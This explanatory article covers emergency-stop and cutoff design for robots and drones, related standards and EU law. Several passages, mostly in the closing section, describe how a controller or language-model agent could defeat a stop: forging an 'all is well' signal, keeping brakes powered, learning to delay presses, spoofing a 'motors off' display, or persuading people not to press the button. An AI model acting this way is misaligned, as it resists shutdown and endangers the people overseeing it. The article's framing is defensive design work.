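The emergency-stop circuit has to cut power to the motors and to the magnet that holds the brakes open. If the learned controller's computer can supply the magnet's current, it can keep the brakes open after a stop, and on a ramp the robot will roll away. The brake pads can wear even when the wiring is correct, so the brakes still need regular tests.

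### Wires, messages and silence

A hardwired stop runs from the button to the drives without passing through any software that the controlled system can change. A stop message, which Ding and colleagues' humanoid cell used, goes to a program that must act on it. Only a hardwired stop passes the test for interlocks, because it would still work if the worst possible program replaced all the software on the robot's main computer.

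A mobile robot can't trail a cable to its operator, so a remote stop has to use radio. The obvious design sends a "stop" message when someone presses the button. If the radio link is down 1% of the time, the stop won't work 1% of the time, and people may not notice until they need it.

In the safer design, a transmitter sends a "keep running" message many times a second, and the robot stops when the messages stop arriving. Suppose the transmitter sends 20 messages a second and the receiver cuts the power after three in a row are lost. At 2 m/s, the robot travels up to 0.3 m before the cutoff. If 1% of messages are lost at random, the robot will stop unnecessarily about once every 14 hours. Waiting for a fourth lost message reduces this to about once every 58 days but adds 0.1 m of travel.

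The device that receives these messages should itself cut the power when they stop. If the robot's main computer receives them and passes on a simple "all is well" signal, the controlled system can keep producing that signal after the messages have stopped. The messages also need an authentication code and a counter, as motor commands on a shared bus do.

A transmitter can be working while nobody is paying attention. For close work with a robot, factories use an enabling switch, which the operator has to hold in a middle position. The robot stops if the operator lets go, for example after fainting, or squeezes hard in alarm.

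### When cutting the power is dangerous

An arm that holds a heavy part above a table will drop if its motors lose power. Spring-applied brakes in the joints prevent most of this, but they take time to engage. In 0.1 s, a freely falling load drops

½ × 9.8 × 0.1² ≈ 0.05 m, or 5 cm.

The gripper has to hold on without power too. A gripper closed by springs does, but a simple suction gripper lets go when its pump stops. With these measures, the designer has to trust only the brakes, the gripper's springs and the circuit that switches them. But if the arm has pinned someone against the table, locking the joints keeps the person there, so rescuers need a way to release the brakes by hand.

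A drone that loses power at 50 m falls and hits the ground at √(2 × 9.8 × 50) ≈ 31 m/s, ignoring air resistance. A 2 kg drone would land with about 980 joules of kinetic energy, almost ten times as much as the 50 kg ground robot has at its top speed.

A controlled landing is much gentler, but it needs the flight controller, motors, battery and position sensors to keep working, so it doesn't help if the flight controller has gone wrong. A parachute needs fewer working parts, and the same drone sinking under one at 5 m/s lands with 25 joules of energy. The parachute's trigger and battery must be separate from the flight controller, and the trigger must also stop the rotors so that they don't tangle the lines. A parachute doesn't have time to open if the drone is close to the ground.

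A balancing humanoid falls over. If a robot 1.3 m tall topples like a rigid rod, its head reaches the floor at about

√(3 × 9.8 × 1.3) ≈ 6.2 m/s.

Ideally, the robot would crouch or sit down before it loses power. But it has to stay balanced on the way down, so the designer must trust a balance controller, the joint drives, the tilt sensors and the battery. On many humanoids the balance controller is a learned policy, so the stop depends on the same software it is meant to stop.

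An independent timer can limit this dependence. When someone presses the button, the robot has two seconds to crouch before the timer cuts the power, whatever the robot's posture. If the policy doesn't respond to the command, the robot falls when the power is cut. The policy now affects only how gently the robot stops. At 1.5 m/s, the robot could walk 3 m in those two seconds and then fall another 1.3 m forward, so bystanders would have to stay at least 4.3 m away. A shorter delay reduces this distance, but the robot will fall more often because it has less time to crouch.

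### Flight termination

The most independent cutoffs are the flight termination systems on rockets and some large drones, which end the flight if the vehicle leaves its permitted area. In the older design, a safety officer on the ground tracks the vehicle and sends a coded radio command. An onboard receiver with its own antenna and battery then stops the engines or fires explosive charges that break up the vehicle.

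In newer systems, an onboard computer takes the position from its own satellite receiver and motion sensors, compares it with stored boundaries, and triggers the termination without a command. The separate position source matters as much as the separate battery, for the same reason that a nuclear plant's protection system should not depend on a sensor it shares with the control system.

The termination system has to act early enough for the vehicle to come down inside the permitted area. For example, if a drone flying at 15 m/s at a height of 100 m stops its rotors, it falls for √(2 × 100 / 9.8) ≈ 4.5 s, ignoring air resistance, and travels about 68 m horizontally. If detecting the problem and stopping the rotors takes another second, the system must act about 83 m before the boundary. A parachute makes the landing gentler, but wind can then carry the drone farther. At a descent rate of 5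 m/s, the drone takes 20 s to land, and a 10 m/s wind carries it 200 m in that time.

In the United States, Part 450 of the federal launch regulations requires a highly reliable flight safety system if a foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.01 expected casualties outside the areas that the operator controls. The design must be 99.9% reliable with 95% confidence. To show this through tests of the complete system alone, a manufacturer would need a number n of successes in a row such that

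0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which gives n = 2,995. Nobody blows up that many rockets, so manufacturers combine duplicate components, tests of individual parts and analysis.

European rules for drones require similar independence. Delegated Regulation 2019/945 defines classes C5 and C6 for certain higher-risk flights over ground that the operator controls. Drones in these classes must give the remote pilot a way to end the flight, and both the termination system and the means of activating it must be independent of the automatic flight control system. The system must force the drone down and prevent it from moving horizontally under power. A device that shared the autopilot's radio or power supply would have trouble meeting the independence requirement.

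A cutoff can be independent of the system it controls and still be too weak to stop it quickly. In April 2023, the termination system on SpaceX's Starship correctly fired its charges after the rocket lost control, but the charges were so weak that the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up. The equivalent mistake for a robot would be to test that the relay opens without testing whether the brakes hold a fully loaded robot on a ramp.

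Aircraft are an exception to the rule that a robot should stop when it no longer receives messages. If a drone over a town loses its radio link, switching off the rotors may drop a working aircraft on someone. Operators usually let the autopilot try to return or land first, so they must trust it while nobody can command it. An onboard termination system with its own position source reduces how much they must rely on the autopilot, because it can enforce the flight boundary without a radio link.

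### Balancing robots still lack a standard

No existing standard fully covers humanoid robots in factories. MTA's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, which proposes a new one, points out that ISO 10218 for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around, that the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing machines, and that ISO 13482 for service robots doesn't apply to industrial sites.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*), was still a committee draft in June 2026. It covers legged and wheeled robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. Novanta, a company in the working group, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so publication is unlikely before mid-2028. The German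 standards body DIN lists the same document as a planned European standard.

The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It leaves out household robots, flying robots and robots that a person steers by remote control. ISO plans a second part on integrating the robots the draft covers into applications. Until the standard is finished, each manufacturer must decide what a humanoid should do when someone presses the emergency stop button.

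A lawsuit against the humanoid robot maker Figure AI describes a dispute over providing an emergency stop. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, filed the complaint in a California federal court on 21 November 2025, claiming that Figure AI fired him days after he raised safety concerns. According to Gizmodo's *You must read this riveting whistleblower lawsuit about allegedly dangerous robots*, the suit describes his efforts to get an emergency stop for the robots that staff worked near, and how the company at first supported those efforts and then largely abandoned them. A summary by the law firm DDG adds that he recommended maintaining a certified emergency-stop system.

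Figure AI says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and calls his allegations false, according to Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*. No court has tested the claims at trial, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026), so they are one side's account. In one incident alleged in the suit, a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in the steel door. A punch takes a fraction of a second, so nobody could have pressed a stop button in time. A force or speed limit in the joint drives might have helped.

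### What the law requires in late 2026

The EU's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 will apply from 20 January 2027 and, according to a note from the Northern Ireland Assembly, will repeal the 2006 Machinery Directive the same day. Until then the directive applies, and it has no comparable section on tampering with safety software.

Annex III of the regulation, in the text on the EU's law database EUR-Lex, contains several rules that correspond to the conditions for runtime assurance:

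- Manufacturers must identify the software and data on which safety depends and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption (condition 1). The machine must also record evidence of any change to its software or configuration.
- The machine and its operators may not change the settings or rules of safety functions in a way that could create a hazard, and this includes changes during a learning phase.
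- Once someone has given a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping.
- The loss of power or of a network connection may not create a hazard, and nothing that the machine holds may fall (condition 6).

Control systems with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with some autonomy must meet additional requirements: they must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and someone must be able to correct the machine at all times. Manufacturers must make it possible to record data on the decisions of software-based safety systems, and the data must be kept for a year.

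A monitor can easily enforce a movement space, but it is harder to say what counts as a "defined task" for a humanoid that takes spoken instructions. It is also unclear whether a network counts as self-evolving if the manufacturer retrains it in the factory and then installs it with fixed weights.

One provision requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts "from third parties". A language-model agent that the manufacturer installed is not obviously a third party, so this provision may not cover it. The rules on corruption and on errors in control logic should still cover interference by the agent, because they apply regardless of who causes the problem.

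Annex III also requires the emergency stop to work in every operating mode and to stop the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. Releasing the button may permit a restart but must not cause one. Where necessary, the stop must trigger safeguarding movements, or allow someone to trigger them, so a humanoid could crouch before it loses power. Machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk are exempt. If a humanoid can crouch first, the risk of it falling would be a poor argument for exempting it.

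According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moves the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* obliges the European Commission to add these requirements to Annex III through further acts, which must apply by 2 August 2028. From January 2027 until those acts apply, manufacturers must follow the existing Annex III without knowing the final AI requirements. EUROGIP expects the effectiveness of these requirements to depend on what the acts contain.

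Manufacturers use standards such as ISO 10218:2025, which is not itself law, to show that they meet legal requirements. The 2025 edition adds rules on cyber threats and safety settings and incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share a workspace with people. It is most useful for a robot arm bolted to the floor. If the arm is on a mobile base, the manufacturer needs other standards for the base. If it is on two legs, the relevant standard is still in committee draft.

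### What the button does not reach

A person needs time to notice a problem, decide to act and reach the button. If that takes 1.5 s, the braking robot travels 3 m before the stop begins and 3.7 m in total, including the usual delay and braking distance. For this reason, the regulation's text on EUR-Lex treats emergency stops as a backup to other protective measures, never a substitute for them.

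Some energy remains after the power is off. A motor drive with capacitors of 2 millifarads charged to 600 volts stores

½ × 0.002 × 600² = 360 joules,

and safe torque off leaves them charged. Raised loads, compressed air and hot tools also remain dangerous. The regulation therefore requires switches that isolate the machine from every energy source, which technicians must be able to lock if reconnection could endanger someone, and a safe way to release whatever energy remains.

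Cutting a robot's power doesn't stop software that runs somewhere else. If a language-model agent on a fleet server controls 40 robots, pressing the emergency stop button on one of them leaves the agent running and the other 39 moving. The operator needs a second stop that halts the whole fleet and doesn't depend on the agent's server. For example, each robot could stop unless it regularly receives a "keep running" message from a separate transmitter that the agent can't access.

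The button also does nothing unless someone presses it, and a warehouse may be empty at night. During the day, a false display may mislead the person next to the robot. Quarta and colleagues made an operator's display show "motors off" while the motors were on. A light wired to the power relay would be more reliable than that display. If stops lower the reward in training, a controller can also learn to delay the press, just as it can learn to avoid takeovers.

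A language-model agent could also talk someone out of pressing the button, for example by claiming that a stop would ruin a shipment or endanger a patient. Employers can make this harder by setting a rule that anyone may stop a robot without first asking permission or giving reasons, and by never punishing people for unnecessary stops.

Designers can also make the robot stop unless a person keeps approving its work, for example by holding down an enabling switch. This suits short tasks under close supervision. Over an eight-hour shift, people start confirming out of habit or tape the switch down, so a robot that works for hours without close supervision needs a monitor and interlocks that are good enough without this approval.
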